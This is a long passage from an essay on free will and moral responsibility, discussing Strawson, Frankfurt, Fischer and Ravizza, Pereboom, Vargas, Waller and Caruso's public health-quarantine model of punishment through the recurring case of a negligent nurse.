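A doctor can read a scan reliably even if earlier events determined every step of her thinking, because her diagnosis depends on what the scan shows. Many compatibilists similarly hold the nurse responsible for skipping the dose check, even if earlier events determined her choice, because she was able to see why the check mattered and to act on that reason. They call this ability *reasons-responsiveness*, the capacity to recognise reasons for acting and to act on them across a range of circumstances. Psychologists can study this capacity, and brain injuries can damage it. If it is enough for responsibility, a humanist can hold people responsible without knowing whether determinism is true.

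### What resentment responds to

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963) approaches responsibility through ordinary relationships. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. Strawson concludes that people care a great deal about the attitudes behind what others do to them, not only about the results.

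Strawson called responses such as resentment, gratitude and guilt *reactive attitudes*. When we have them, we treat someone as a participant in a relationship. Resentment rests on a demand that other people show us a reasonable degree of goodwill. The patient may resent the nurse because she cared more about leaving early than about his safety. His sister may feel indignant on his behalf, and the nurse may feel guilty. Strawson thinks these responses go together, and that a person who had one kind with no trace of the others would be far below or far above ordinary humanity.

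People stop resenting an injury for two kinds of reason, which later philosophers call excuses and exemptions. An *excuse* changes how they see the act. If the pharmacy had mislabeled the vial, the nurse could have harmed the patient despite caring about him as much as anyone could ask. He would have no reason to resent her and could still expect goodwill from her.

An *exemption* changes how we see the person. Strawson's examples include young children and people with severe delusions. We tend to take what he calls the *objective attitude* towards them, thinking about how to treat, train or manage them. If you take this attitude towards someone, Strawson writes, "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". The attitude can include pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment.

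Determinism would not give everyone an excuse, because people could still know what they are doing and mean harm if it were true. Strawson says that if everyone who caused an injury had a good excuse, it would be because of "the reign of universal goodwill". He also says that determinism could not exempt everyone, because not everyone can be abnormal. He admits that this looks too easy. A sceptic claims that even normal people lack something that blame requires.

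Strawson's better argument is that when we exempt people in practice, determinism is not the reason. As a child grows up, her parents gradually begin to resent some of what she does and to expect her to answer for it. She can't be gradually emerging from determinism, because it either applies to a piece of behaviour or does not. She is gradually acquiring an understanding of other people and some control over herself. Similarly, a psychoanalyst who helps a patient understand his own motives may make him more responsible, but not by making his behaviour less determined.

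So our reason for exempting children from responsibility is not that we think their behaviour is determined. Determinism could still be a good reason to exempt adults, even if nobody has used it as one. To answer a sceptic, a compatibilist has to say which capacities adults have and why these are enough to make them responsible.

### Whether people could give up resentment

Strawson did not think he needed such an answer. He found it "practically inconceivable" that accepting a general theory could make people give up the reactive attitudes altogether. We can take the objective attitude towards a normal adult for a while, out of curiosity or to escape the strain of a relationship, but nobody can keep it up towards everyone. He added that it is useless to ask whether we ought to do something that human nature does not allow. If we did have the choice, he thought we should base it on what human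 life would gain or lose, and that the truth of determinism would be irrelevant.

This is very plausible as a claim about *all* the reactive attitudes, since someone who felt no gratitude, hurt or reciprocal love would hardly have relationships. But people do give up particular attitudes in particular areas of life. They no longer resent a person for having a seizure, and a hospital can train its managers to investigate mistakes without anger. Strawson himself leaves plenty of room for criticising and modifying such attitudes. We may therefore be able to keep love and gratitude and give up only the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, as a sceptic might want.

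Our inability to give up an attitude doesn't show that it is fair. Harmless spiders, for example, would still be harmless even if nobody could stop fearing them. Strawson compares the reactive attitudes to induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. We can improve our methods of induction, but we can't justify the whole practice from outside, and we go on relying on it. McKenna and Russell's introduction to *Perspectives on P.F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment"* opens with Strawson's remark that our disposition to these attitudes is "naturally secured" against arguments that they are unwarranted.

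But the sceptic starts from a principle people in the practice already accept, that it is unfair to make someone suffer for what he couldn't help, and asks them to apply it consistently. The practice can be secure against her argument even if no one has answered it. Her argument is most troubling for Strawson's further claim that readiness to accept an offender's suffering is part of the same web of attitudes. The patient can be angry with the nurse, demand an apology and stop trusting her without wanting her to suffer.

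### Frankfurt's standby intervener

People often excuse themselves by saying "I couldn't help it" or "I had no choice". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) suggests that they are relying on the principle that people are morally responsible only for acts they could have avoided. If that principle is true, and the consequence argument shows that determinism leaves nobody able to do otherwise, determinism rules out responsibility.

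The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued against the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. In his example, a man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not reveal himself. He watches Jones make up his mind, and if Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him do it by a threat, a potion or direct interference with his brain. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

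Frankfurt's explanation is that Black played no part in what Jones did. We excuse someone who acted under a threat because the threat is why he acted, not merely because he had no alternative.

The best-known objection, which David Widerker and Robert Kane developed, asks how Black knows when to step in. In a footnote, Frankfurt imagines that Jones's face has always twitched when he was about to decide one way and never when he was about to decide the other. The twitch must either guarantee the decision or not:

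- **It guarantees the decision.** Then something earlier determined what Jones decided. Libertarians will not agree that he is responsible, and Frankfurt can't simply assume that he is.
- **It does not guarantee the decision.** Then Jones could still have decided differently after the twitch, so he had an alternative after all.

Alfred Mele and David Robb designed a case to avoid this dilemma in *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998). Black starts a process in Jones's brain without waiting for a sign. The process will make Jones reach the decision at noon unless he reaches it by himself at noon. Jones's own deliberation is undetermined, and he does reach the decision by himself. Whether the case works depends partly on whether Black's process could reliably produce the decision if Jones's deliberation led to the opposite one at the same moment, and philosophers disagree about that.

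Even a successful case of this kind would not show that determinism leaves responsibility intact. Black removes Jones's alternatives without affecting what Jones does, whereas in a deterministic world the past both removes a person's alternatives and produces her action. Derk Pereboom accepts that at least one case of Frankfurt's kind succeeds, but he is still a sceptic about responsibility because he thinks it depends on where an action comes from. Frankfurt's case is still useful because it directs attention to the process that actually led the person to act.

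### Fischer and Ravizza's theory

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza based a theory on that process in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They say a person is responsible only for what is under her *guidance control*. She has guidance control of an action if and only if it comes from a mechanism that is her own and moderately reasons-responsive.

A *mechanism* is whatever process leads to the action, such as deliberation, a habit or a seizure. Fischer and Ravizza test the mechanism instead of the whole person because of cases like Frankfurt's. With Black standing by, Jones would have done the same thing whatever reasons he had. But without interference from Black, Jones's own deliberation would have led him to act differently given a good enough reason.

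*Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* explains why Fischer and Ravizza reject two simple accounts of how responsive to reasons a mechanism must be for moral responsibility. If it had to respond to *every* sufficient reason, a shoplifter who knows he shouldn't steal but gives in to an ordinary temptation would not be responsible. If it had to respond to only *one* possible reason, the test would be too easy to pass. A shoplifter would pass even if the only thing that would stop him was a teenager in the café next door reading a certain novel. He would be responding to a reason of sorts, but not in a way that suggests he understands reasons.

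Their own answer has these parts:

- **Receptivity.** While acting on the mechanism, the person recognises reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand. She sees how reasons fit together and why some are stronger than others. The pattern also has to have some basis in reality.
- **Reactivity.** In at least one possible situation where she has a sufficient reason to act differently, the same mechanism leads her to act differently for that reason. It need not be a moral reason.
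- **Ownership.** The mechanism is hers because she has *taken responsibility* for mechanisms of that kind. As Ovenden, in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip*, puts it, she sees herself as the agent of the behaviour they produce. Fischer and Ravizza add that she must see herself as a fair target of the reactive attitudes, and must have reached this view from appropriate evidence.

To test receptivity, they imagine an interviewer who asks the person about real and invented situations. Suppose a nurse says that she would check the dose for a child of five but sees no reason to check it for a child of four. She recognises a reason to check the five-year-old's dose, but unless she can explain why the two cases differ, she doesn't understand that reason.

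The test for reactivity is much weaker, because Fischer and Ravizza think reactivity is "all of a piece". If a mechanism can lead someone to act on one reason, they say, it can also lead her to act on any other reason she recognises, even if she often fails to do so.

The ownership condition may excuse people who don't believe in moral responsibility. *Replies* (Fischer and Ravizza, 2000) discusses Phil, a committed hard determinist who does not think that he or anyone else is out of control, but who regards moral responsibility as "a very useful myth". If Phil sincerely denies that he is a fair target for resentment, he may not own his mechanism in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, but it would be strange if his philosophical views could excuse him. It would be better to require only that people see their actions as their own doing, which Phil does.

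### Applying the theory to the nurse

The nurse who skips the check to leave early easily meets all the conditions. She knows the rule and its purpose. If asked, she would say that a stronger drug or a more fragile patient makes a check more important. She would probably have turned back if a colleague had told her the dose looked wrong. She thinks of her decisions as her own. Under the theory, she is responsible even in a deterministic world, because responsibility depends on what she would have done in different circumstances and doesn't require that she could have acted differently in exactly the same ones.

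Now suppose she leaves the chart unread because she has a seizure. No reason could have changed what her body did, so she is not responsible for the omission. She could still be responsible for an earlier decision, such as hiding her epilepsy from the hospital or skipping her medication, if she was able to respond to reasons when she made it.

Severe addiction is a harder case. Suppose the nurse depends on opioids, is in withdrawal and leaves to find a dose. She may know that she is putting her patient at risk, which makes her receptive to reasons. She might also have stayed if her manager had been standing in the doorway, and for Fischer and Ravizza that single reaction would be enough to make her reactive to reasons too.

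Fischer and Ravizza assume that a mechanism able to react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any such reason, but this may be false. Alfred Mele's counterexample is a man with agoraphobia so severe that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. He sees other good reasons to go out, including his daughter's wedding next door, but can't act on them. The theory seems to imply that he is in control when he misses the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza can reply that a fire would set off a different mechanism, but then they need a way to tell mechanisms apart that doesn't depend on whom we already want to excuse. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) also argues, from research on psychopathy, that reactivity divides into at least two systems.

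A better test would be how many reasons can move a person and how strong they have to be. If only a manager in the doorway could have stopped the nurse from leaving, the nurse had much less control than a colleague who would have stayed because the patient looked frightened. Responsibility would then come in degrees, and evidence about how her behaviour changes with circumstances would help measure it.

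Coercion shows that responsibility depends on more than reasons-responsiveness. Suppose a man threatens to hurt the nurse's daughter unless she leaves at once. She weighs the threat against the risk to her patient and leaves. She deliberates very well, so she has the capacity to respond to reasons. She has an excuse in Strawson's sense because leaving did not show that she cared too little about the patient. She would not have that excuse if she had already decided to leave early and the threat made no difference, as Frankfurt's argument implies. If the threat had terrified her so much that she could think of nothing else, she might also have lacked the capacity for a few minutes.

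### What research on autism can test

*Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* uses psychological research to challenge Fischer and Ravizza. Studies have found that autistic people distinguish moral rules from conventions at least as well as others do, and that they judge a harmful act to be wrong even if someone in authority allowed it. They therefore seem receptive to moral reasons, but some have trouble imagining an alternative situation unless someone describes it to them.

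In one standard task, a child watches one puppet put a ball in a box and leave, then a second puppet move the ball to a basket. The experimenter asks where the first puppet will think the ball is. Donald Peterson and Dermot Bowler compared this with a task that stated the alternative explicitly by asking what would have been the case had a certain event not happened. Of the autistic participants who passed the explicit task, 44 per cent also passed the puppet task, against 76 per cent of a comparison group. Autistic children did better when later researchers told them what a character falsely believed.

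The paper argues that an autistic person could therefore meet all of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions and still not be responsible for some actions. This inference is weaker than it seems, because someone who fails to imagine that a remark will hurt, but would have kept quiet if a friend had pointed it out, didn't realise what she was doing. That excuses the remark without exempting her from responsibility in general. It would be a serious mistake to treat results from children's puppet tasks as evidence that autistic adults in general are not responsible. The research does show that recognising a reason can involve several abilities, and that a person may have some without the others.

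### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom argues that a person could have all of these capacities and still not be responsible. In each of Pereboom's four cases, Professor Plum decides to kill White for selfish reasons. Plum reasons about what to do, could have responded to different reasons, approves of his own desire and does not act on an irresistible urge.

1. **Direct manipulation.** Just before Plum starts to think about White, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish. They know that this will lead him to kill White, and he would not have done so otherwise.
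2. **Programming.** Neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life so that his reasoning is often selfish. They intend this to lead him, years later, to decide to kill White.
3. **Upbringing.** No neuroscientists are involved. Plum's community brings him up to reason in the same selfish way, and this leads to the same decision.
4. **Ordinary determinism.** Nobody manipulates Plum or sets out to make him selfish. The past and the laws of nature lead him to the same reasoning and the same decision.

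Pereboom expects readers to judge that Plum is not responsible in the button case. He argues that nothing relevant to responsibility changes from one case to the next, so Plum is not responsible in an ordinary deterministic world either. He thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision in all four cases.

The details of the button matter because if neuroscientists controlled Plum at every moment, he would look like a puppet, and we could learn little from the case about ordinary people. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, therefore compares their influence to that of a bad smell or a disappointing result for one's team, which can make people behave worse without taking away their agency. In his example, the neuroscientists add 15 units of selfishness, the least that will lead Plum to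 kill White in exactly these circumstances. If Plum had just heard about an unexpected pay rise, it would have taken 16 units, so with only 15 he would have spared White.

### Accepting or rejecting Plum's responsibility

Some compatibilists take a *hard line* and say that Plum is responsible in all four cases. As De Marco and Cyr explain in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, Michael McKenna reverses Pereboom's argument by starting from the ordinary case. A reader who hasn't made up her mind about determinism has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in that case, so she should leave the question open. If nothing relevant changes between the cases, she should also leave it open when the neuroscientists press the button. Defenders of this reply point out that new parents and religious converts sometimes report sudden changes in their values that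 they neither foresaw nor controlled, yet we usually still hold them responsible.

McKenna's reply shows that Pereboom's argument is not decisive, and Pereboom agrees that a compatibilist can judge the cases differently without being irrational. But the reply gives no positive reason to think that Plum deserves blame. People may be reluctant to blame him partly because they are angry at the neuroscientists, but this can't be the whole explanation. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, a very kind woman who wakes up with murderous values after an electromagnetic storm passes over her house. She deliberates, decides to kill a neighbour and does so. Many people would still hesitate to blame her, although nobody manipulated her.

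Other compatibilists take a *soft line* and look for a relevant difference between the cases. Fischer thinks that Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists press the button, because the mechanism they set off is not Plum's own. But he thinks Plum can be responsible if they programmed him at birth. Pereboom replies that good news or a bad smell can briefly affect a person's mechanism without making it any less their own. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) argues that the button undermines Plum's agency itself, not just his freedom. That is plausible if the neuroscientists control him constantly, but less plausible if they nudge him once, with no more effect than a bad smell.

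The soft line also has a more general problem, because a sceptic can usually invent a new case without the difference that the compatibilist cites. Suppose a compatibilist says that the neuroscientists wrong Plum by bypassing his powers of reasoning. Mele imagines a goddess who creates a fertilised human egg so that the man it becomes will do one particular thing 30 years later. She acts before he has any powers of reasoning to bypass, yet many people still doubt that he is responsible.

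These cases may trouble us for some reason other than determinism. If there had been a small undetermined chance that Plum would faint just before he decided, his decision would not have been inevitable, but he would seem no more responsible for it. This makes the argument harder for libertarians to use, since manipulation seems to threaten undetermined choices too. Sceptics can accept that, because they do not think chance gives people the control that responsibility requires.

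It also matters which kind of responsibility we mean. Even if Plum's programmers did their work when he was a baby, White's family could still say that the murder was Plum's act, ask him to justify it and expect him to understand why they were angry. It is much harder to believe that he deserves to suffer for carrying out the programmers' plan, regardless of any good his suffering would do. If he is no different from the rest of us in any relevant way, the same doubt applies to everyone.

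In *Free Will Revolution Continued*, Fischer distinguishes the concept of moral responsibility from the conditions for applying it, and says he has not argued for any particular version of the concept. A reader could therefore accept Fischer and Ravizza's theory of reasons-responsiveness as a test of who is answerable without concluding that anyone who passes it has basic desert.

### Whether upbringing can remove the capacity

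Plum can recognise moral reasons and sometimes acts on them. Susan Wolf held that a person loses nothing by being unable to miss the right answer. She also invented a character, JoJo, who may be unable to see it. He is the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country. He grows up admiring his father, and as an adult he imprisons and tortures people on a whim. He does this because he wants to, not because anyone forces him, and on reflection he approves of the kind of person he is.

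Wolf used the case of JoJo against the *real self view*, the view that people are responsible for actions that express their deepest values. JoJo's cruelty expresses his, but Wolf argues that he is not responsible for it, because his upbringing has left him unable to tell right from wrong. She expected most people to agree, but Faraci and Shoemaker report in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* that experimental data on people's intuitions do not seem to support her. That weakens her appeal to common opinion, though ordinary readers may also doubt that JoJo is as incapable as she says.

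On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, JoJo is exempt only if he cannot recognise moral reasons in an intelligible pattern. Their imaginary interviewer could ask him whether it would be wrong for someone to torture *him*, and why his victims are different. If he sees the point of these questions but dismisses them because he enjoys his power, he has the capacity and refuses to use it. If other people's pain never strikes him as a reason for anything, even after years away from his father's court, he probably lacks the capacity. A compatibilist can excuse him in that case without excusing Plum.

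A cruel upbringing does not always remove the capacity to respond to reasons. Sarah and Angelina Grimké grew up in a slaveholding family in South Carolina and became prominent abolitionists. Their example shows that some people can see past the values they grew up with, but not that everyone can. Strawson includes being "peculiarly unfortunate in his formative circumstances" among the things that lead us to take the objective attitude towards someone. Such misfortune comes in degrees, so it will often be fairer to say that a bad upbringing made it harder for someone to recognise a reason than to say that he could or couldn't.

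### Blame as a way of cultivating the capacity

If upbringing can weaken people's capacity to respond to moral reasons, other people's reactions may be able to strengthen it. In *Building Better Beings* (2013), the philosopher Manuel Vargas uses this idea to justify blame. On his view, which he calls *revisionism*, what we ought to think about responsibility "conflicts with important threads" of what we do think (quoted in a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). He doesn't expect any theory to preserve everything people want from free will, so he looks for one that is compatible with science and still justifies holding people responsible.

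*Building a better theory of responsibility* (2015) divides Vargas's proposal into two parts. The first is that a responsible person has the capacity, in her actual situation, to detect and respond to moral considerations. The second is that holding people responsible is justified because it fosters this capacity across the community. When a ward manager criticises the nurse and asks her to explain herself, he draws her attention to the reason she neglected, and her colleagues also learn that it matters.

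Vargas also holds that a person's ability to recognise and act on good reasons depends on her circumstances. The nurse may have this ability on a quiet ward but not when six patients need her at once. A hospital could therefore make its nurses more responsible by employing enough of them. This fits the claim in Kurtz and Wilson's manifesto that society can increase people's freedom of choice.

Strawson criticised earlier philosophers who defended blame only as a tool for regulating behaviour, because they forgot that blame expresses what people feel. Vargas can avoid much of this criticism by justifying the practice as a whole, so the patient does not have to calculate whether resentment will improve the nurse before he feels it. McGeer (2014) reads Strawson as defending responsibility partly by its consequences, and Strawson grants that the usefulness of moral practices is worth emphasising.

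How the two parts of Vargas's theory fit together is less clear, and *Building a better theory of responsibility* also challenges him on this point. If blame is justified by its effects, why should it matter whether the person had the capacity to respond to reasons when she acted? Blaming a nurse who had a seizure might make her colleagues more careful. Vargas could answer that people learn more about moral reasons when blame follows only acts that reasons could have prevented. That is plausible, but it depends on how blame affects people. If harsh blame leads nurses to hide their mistakes, then under his theory the hospital has a reason to blame them more gently.

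Vargas says his theory accounts for desert as well as blame, and in one sense it can. A footballer who commits a foul deserves the penalty because the rules call for it, and we can justify the rules by what they do for the game. The nurse can deserve blame in the same way, because she broke a norm that serves a good purpose. But basic desert can't depend on any such purpose. The imaginary judge who punishes people after death could no longer cultivate their capacities, so Vargas's theory would give him no reason to treat the nurse worse than a colleague who always made the check.

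## Responsibility without deserved blame

If nobody has basic desert, the imaginary judge who punishes people after death has no reason to treat the nurse worse than a careful colleague. The ward manager's situation is different because the patient is still on the ward, the nurse may be giving injections again next week, and other nurses will notice how the hospital responds. Most free will sceptics think facts like these justify holding the nurse to account. They defend *forward-looking responsibility*, which means holding people to account to protect others, repair relationships and improve conduct.

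### Blame as moral protest

Blaming someone often includes the thought that she ought to suffer for what she did. Derk Pereboom describes a kind of blame without this thought in *The Stance of Moral Protest*, a chapter of *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions*. On his account, to blame the nurse is to take a stand against what she did. The protest may improve her conduct, mend her relationship with the patient and protect other patients. Pereboom adds that it can restore the victim's integrity, presumably because the patient, or someone speaking for him, refuses to accept that his safety mattered less than her evening.

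The ward manager can therefore still question the nurse, expect an apology and make her retrain. But he can't humiliate her in front of her colleagues on the grounds that she deserves it, or keep her suspended once she is safe to work.

Even a fair protest may hurt a nurse who has just harmed a patient. Pereboom distinguishes *guilt* from *regret*. Both are painful responses to one's own wrongdoing, but only guilt, as he defines it, includes the thought that one deserves the pain. The nurse may not know which she feels. The distinction matters more to the people around her than to her, because if she doesn't deserve her pain, they have no reason to prolong it after she has learned from it.

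Pereboom also wants to replace resentment and indignation with disappointment, sorrow and moral concern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people can use these emotions to communicate the same things to a wrongdoer as they would with anger, with less risk of making her defensive. P. F. Strawson doubted that people could give up resentment. The philosopher Shaun Nichols gives sceptics a partial answer to this doubt by distinguishing immediate emotional reactions from ones that involve reflection. The patient probably can't help being furious when he learns what happened. A sceptic asks only that, on reflection, he not treat his fury as a reason to harm her.

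Protest makes sense only if the person can understand it, so sceptics need the idea of reasons-responsiveness as much as compatibilists do. It would be pointless to protest to a nurse about her seizure. A harder case is a nurse who fully understands criticism but always behaves worse after being criticised. If confronting her would help no one, Pereboom seems to have no reason to do it. Many people will feel that she is still to blame. A sceptic can agree that she acted wrongly and that the act reflects badly on her, but not that she ought to suffer for it.

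### Waller's rejection of moral responsibility

Bruce Waller wanted to abolish moral responsibility rather than reform it. He thought deserving blame would require "the godlike power of making ourselves from scratch", which nobody has. Yet he believed in free will, which he understood roughly as the ability to find a range of options and choose among them. In a Syndicate symposium on Waller's book *The Stubborn System of Moral Responsibility*, Gregg Caruso agrees with much of the book but disputes its claim that free will exists. Their disagreement is partly about terminology, because Caruso uses "free will" to mean the control that basic desert requires, and Waller also denies that anyone has that control.

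Waller kept take-charge responsibility, the kind a person has when she agrees to organise a conference. If a snowstorm stops the speakers from arriving, nobody blames her, even though she was in charge. Sceptics say that she also doesn't deserve blame if the conference fails because she is lazy, since she didn't ultimately make herself lazy. Unlike the snowstorm, though, her laziness matters to whoever chooses the next organiser, because it is evidence of how she would do the job next time.

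Waller thought that without moral responsibility we could "look more clearly at the causes" of what people do. A ward manager who has decided that the nurse is careless may never ask why the check takes several minutes, or why the ward leaves injections to nurses at the end of long shifts. Waller also thought that a "strike back" emotion, the urge to hit out when something hurts us, helps sustain belief in moral responsibility. That might explain why people hold the belief so firmly, but it would not show that the belief is false.

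In practice Waller and Pereboom would treat the nurse in similar ways. Pereboom's account does more for the patient, who may want someone to acknowledge that the nurse wronged him, and not only to hear that the hospital has improved its rota. Waller worries that people who set out to protest calmly will slip back into wanting her to suffer. Pereboom needs to take that worry seriously, because the nurse may find it hard to tell calm protest from a desire to see her suffer.

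### The debate in *Just Deserts*

Daniel Dennett thinks people can deserve blame and punishment in a more modest sense, much as a footballer who commits a foul deserves the penalty under rules that are good for the game. He and Caruso debated this in their book *Just Deserts* (2021).

In *Retributivism, free will skepticism and the public health-quarantine model*, Caruso makes three replies to views like Dennett's. One is that a penalty we justify by its effects is an incentive, so nobody genuinely deserves it. This conclusion is hasty, because a footballer who commits a foul deserves the penalty whatever purpose the rules serve.

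He also doubts that treating people as deserving blame has the benefits Dennett expects. He says that talk of just deserts often excuses harsh treatment and makes inequality look fair. Whether he is right is a factual question, and the answer may differ between a hospital and a prison.

In his last reply, Caruso argues that if compatibilism requires only useful, forward-looking responsibility, then almost everyone is a compatibilist, including him. He would therefore reserve the name for people who think determinism is compatible with basic desert. Even after agreeing on terms, he and Dennett still disagree about whether a society does better if its members keep telling one another that they deserve what they get.

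Caruso's 2026 book *How to Live Well Without Free Will* deals with private life. The physicist Sean Carroll (2026) says in his introduction to episode 369 of the podcast *Mindscape* that the book is about how people who lack free will can still have love and friendship and make good choices. Carroll stresses that Caruso does not deny that people make choices, and concludes that he and Caruso differ over some terminology but are "not that far apart" on substance.

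### The burden of proof for punishment

Thirty undeserved years in prison is a far greater wrong than an undeserved telling-off. *Retributivism* is the view that desert justifies punishment. Its strictest defenders think that the state must punish the guilty even if nobody benefits. Immanuel Kant imagined an island people deciding to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, and said that they should first execute the last murderer in prison.

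Caruso (2018), in *Justice without Retribution*, offers an argument against retributivism that does not assume free will scepticism is true. He builds on work by Pereboom and others, and argues roughly as follows:

1. Legal punishment does people serious harm, so the case for it must meet a high standard. If there is a significant chance that the justification is unsound, punishing is seriously wrong unless something else outweighs this.
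2. Retributivists justify punishment by assuming that wrongdoers have basic desert.
3. So if the case for basic desert falls short of the high standard, retributive punishment is seriously wrong, at least on the face of it.
4. It does fall short, because libertarian and compatibilist defences of basic desert both face powerful objections that nobody has resolved.
5. Therefore retributive punishment is unjustified.

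The standard comes from criminal courts, where a prosecutor who wants to take away someone's freedom has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case about money, the claimant usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Caruso thinks it would be odd to demand proof beyond reasonable doubt that the accused fired the gun, but much less certainty that anyone who fires a gun deserves to suffer.

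A retributivist can answer that sparing murderers also risks injustice, because they may deserve to suffer. But courts already prefer freeing a guilty person to imprisoning an innocent one. The argument is persuasive against punishment that rests on desert alone. It has much less force against *weak retributivism*, which says that the state may punish only people who deserve it and must also have some other reason, such as public safety. On this view, desert limits punishment more than it justifies it.

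Elizabeth Shaw, another sceptic, points out that detaining dangerous people also does them serious harm, so Caruso should hold his own proposals to the same standard. He replies that detention rests on the right of self-defence, which almost everyone accepts. On his view, the state must establish that the particular person is dangerous enough, but it need not settle the dispute about free will. This is a good answer to the philosophical problem, but a practical one remains because predictions of violence rarely come close to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

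### The public health-quarantine model

Pereboom compared dangerous offenders with people who carry dangerous diseases. Most carriers did nothing to deserve confinement, yet we accept that a state may sometimes quarantine them. If that is fair, it may also be fair to confine a dangerous offender who doesn't deserve to suffer. Caruso's *Free Will Skepticism and Criminal Behavior* develops this comparison into the *public health-quarantine model*.

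The model starts from the right to prevent harm. You may defend yourself against an attacker even if he is delirious and not to blame. Caruso combines this right with John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrict a person's liberty against his will only to prevent harm to others. An act that harms only the person who does it should therefore not be a crime. Caruso suggests that private marijuana use may be an example.

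The state must then choose the least restrictive measure that will protect people. Most people with HIV can avoid passing it on by taking precautions, so quarantining them isn't justified. Mary Mallon, the cook known as Typhoid Mary, refused to wash her hands or give up cooking, and Caruso thinks a refusal like hers can justify confinement. Driving through a stop sign, which he compares to having a common cold, puts others at some risk, but not enough to justify more than a modest fine. The nurse should be supervised and retrained, and perhaps banned from giving injections if these measures fail.

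A state that confines people for the benefit of others owes them help. Doctors try to cure the patients they quarantine, and for the same reason prisons should try to rehabilitate prisoners. Caruso adopts Norway's *principle of normality*, under which prisoners lose their liberty but keep their other rights, and life in prison is as much like life outside as possible. He would immediately end the practice of keeping prisoners alone in small cells for 23 hours a day, sometimes for decades.

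Caruso gives priority to preventing crime, which Pereboom's original quarantine comparison only allowed for. Health officials use quarantine when they have failed to prevent an outbreak, and Caruso thinks of prison in the same way. He would spend more on reducing poverty and on treating addiction and mental illness. About 20 per cent of American prisoners have a serious mental illness, according to studies he cites, and people with severe mental illness are three times as likely to be in jail or prison as in a mental health facility. A retributivist could support all these policies, but a sceptic has no competing reason to spend the money on making offenders suffer.

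### Detention before a crime and without end

Caruso argues that the police should not lock up a man just because his brain scan or background suggests that he will become violent, even though the reasoning that lets a health authority quarantine someone who has not yet infected anybody seems to permit it. Screening for violence is unreliable and intrusive, he says, and governments would probably misuse the power. He also thinks adults who can respond to reasons are entitled to a presumption of harmlessness, much as defendants are entitled to a presumption of innocence. The police can try to persuade such a man, and until he acts they can't know which reasons will move him. If he has posted a video of his plans, that may already be a crime.

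Caruso allows exceptions. Suppose someone has secretly given a man a drug that makes it virtually certain he will commit a murder within a week, and there is no antidote. Caruso would detain him until the drug wears off. He reports that the retributivists he has asked would too, even though the man has done nothing to deserve detention.

This reply works well for now, but much of it depends on the limits of current science. If a future test could identify murderers in advance with 99 per cent accuracy, only the presumption of harmlessness would protect people who failed it. Caruso also bases this presumption on respect for persons, and that reason is more important to the model than the unreliability of the tests.

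Michael Corrado, a legal scholar who shares Caruso's doubts about free will, objects that quarantine has no natural end. A retributive sentence stops when the offender has suffered as much as he deserves, but a dangerous person might be quarantined for life. Caruso proposes a maximum of about 20 years, with extensions only if the state proves at regular intervals that the prisoner is still a serious threat. He points to Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011 and received a 21-year sentence that the state can extend by five years at a time.

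Caruso adds that belief in desert has not kept American sentences short. One in seven prisoners in the United States is serving a life sentence or one that is effectively as long. A 2016 report by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, found that 39 per cent of American prisoners, about 576,000 people, were held with little public safety rationale. These figures are evidence against the American system, but a retributivist could also favour short sentences. Caruso's 20-year limit is a sensible safeguard, but he added it for reasons other than the comparison with disease. That comparison does not support a fixed limit, since a patient who is still infectious is not released after a set time.

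### Using people and deterring others

Suppose a town is about to riot over an unsolved murder, and the police could prevent the riot by framing a harmless man. If only the consequences mattered, framing him might be the right thing to do. Retributivists say we need desert to protect him. But the right of self-defence gives him the same protection, because it permits action only against the source of a threat. The man isn't the source of the riot, so the state may not detain him to stop it.

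The same rule forbids the state from making a sentence harsher to deter other people. Caruso accepts only what he and Pereboom call free deterrence, the deterrent effect of measures already justified on other grounds. Pereboom has come to doubt that this is enough for crimes such as large-scale fraud. A banker who expects to make millions may not worry much about losing his licence to trade. Pereboom would therefore permit some fines and short prison terms as deterrents, provided the offender can still live a reasonably good life.

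Caruso rejects this because it uses one person to influence others. He also argues that short prison sentences work badly. In England and Wales in late 2016, the reoffending rate was 65.5 per cent after prison sentences of a year or less, and 38 per cent after community orders and suspended sentences. Courts may send people to prison partly because they are more likely to reoffend, which would explain some of the gap. The figures also cover only people who had already been sentenced, while Pereboom's argument is that the threat of prison might deter bankers from committing fraud at all.

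Caruso has a better point about fines. After several speeding tickets, he paid a district attorney $250 and kept his licence. A driver who needs his car to earn a living and can't find $250 might lose his licence, then his income, and eventually end up in jail. This is a strong argument against flat fines, but courts could set fines according to income, as they do in Finland. Caruso would also make fraudsters compensate their victims through the civil courts and have companies supervise their staff more closely. These measures may deter some people, but someone who expects to lose only what he stole, and only if he is caught, still has a reason to try. Pereboom's position seems more realistic here, though it requires him to accept using people to a limited extent.

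### Whether treatment denies a person's dignity

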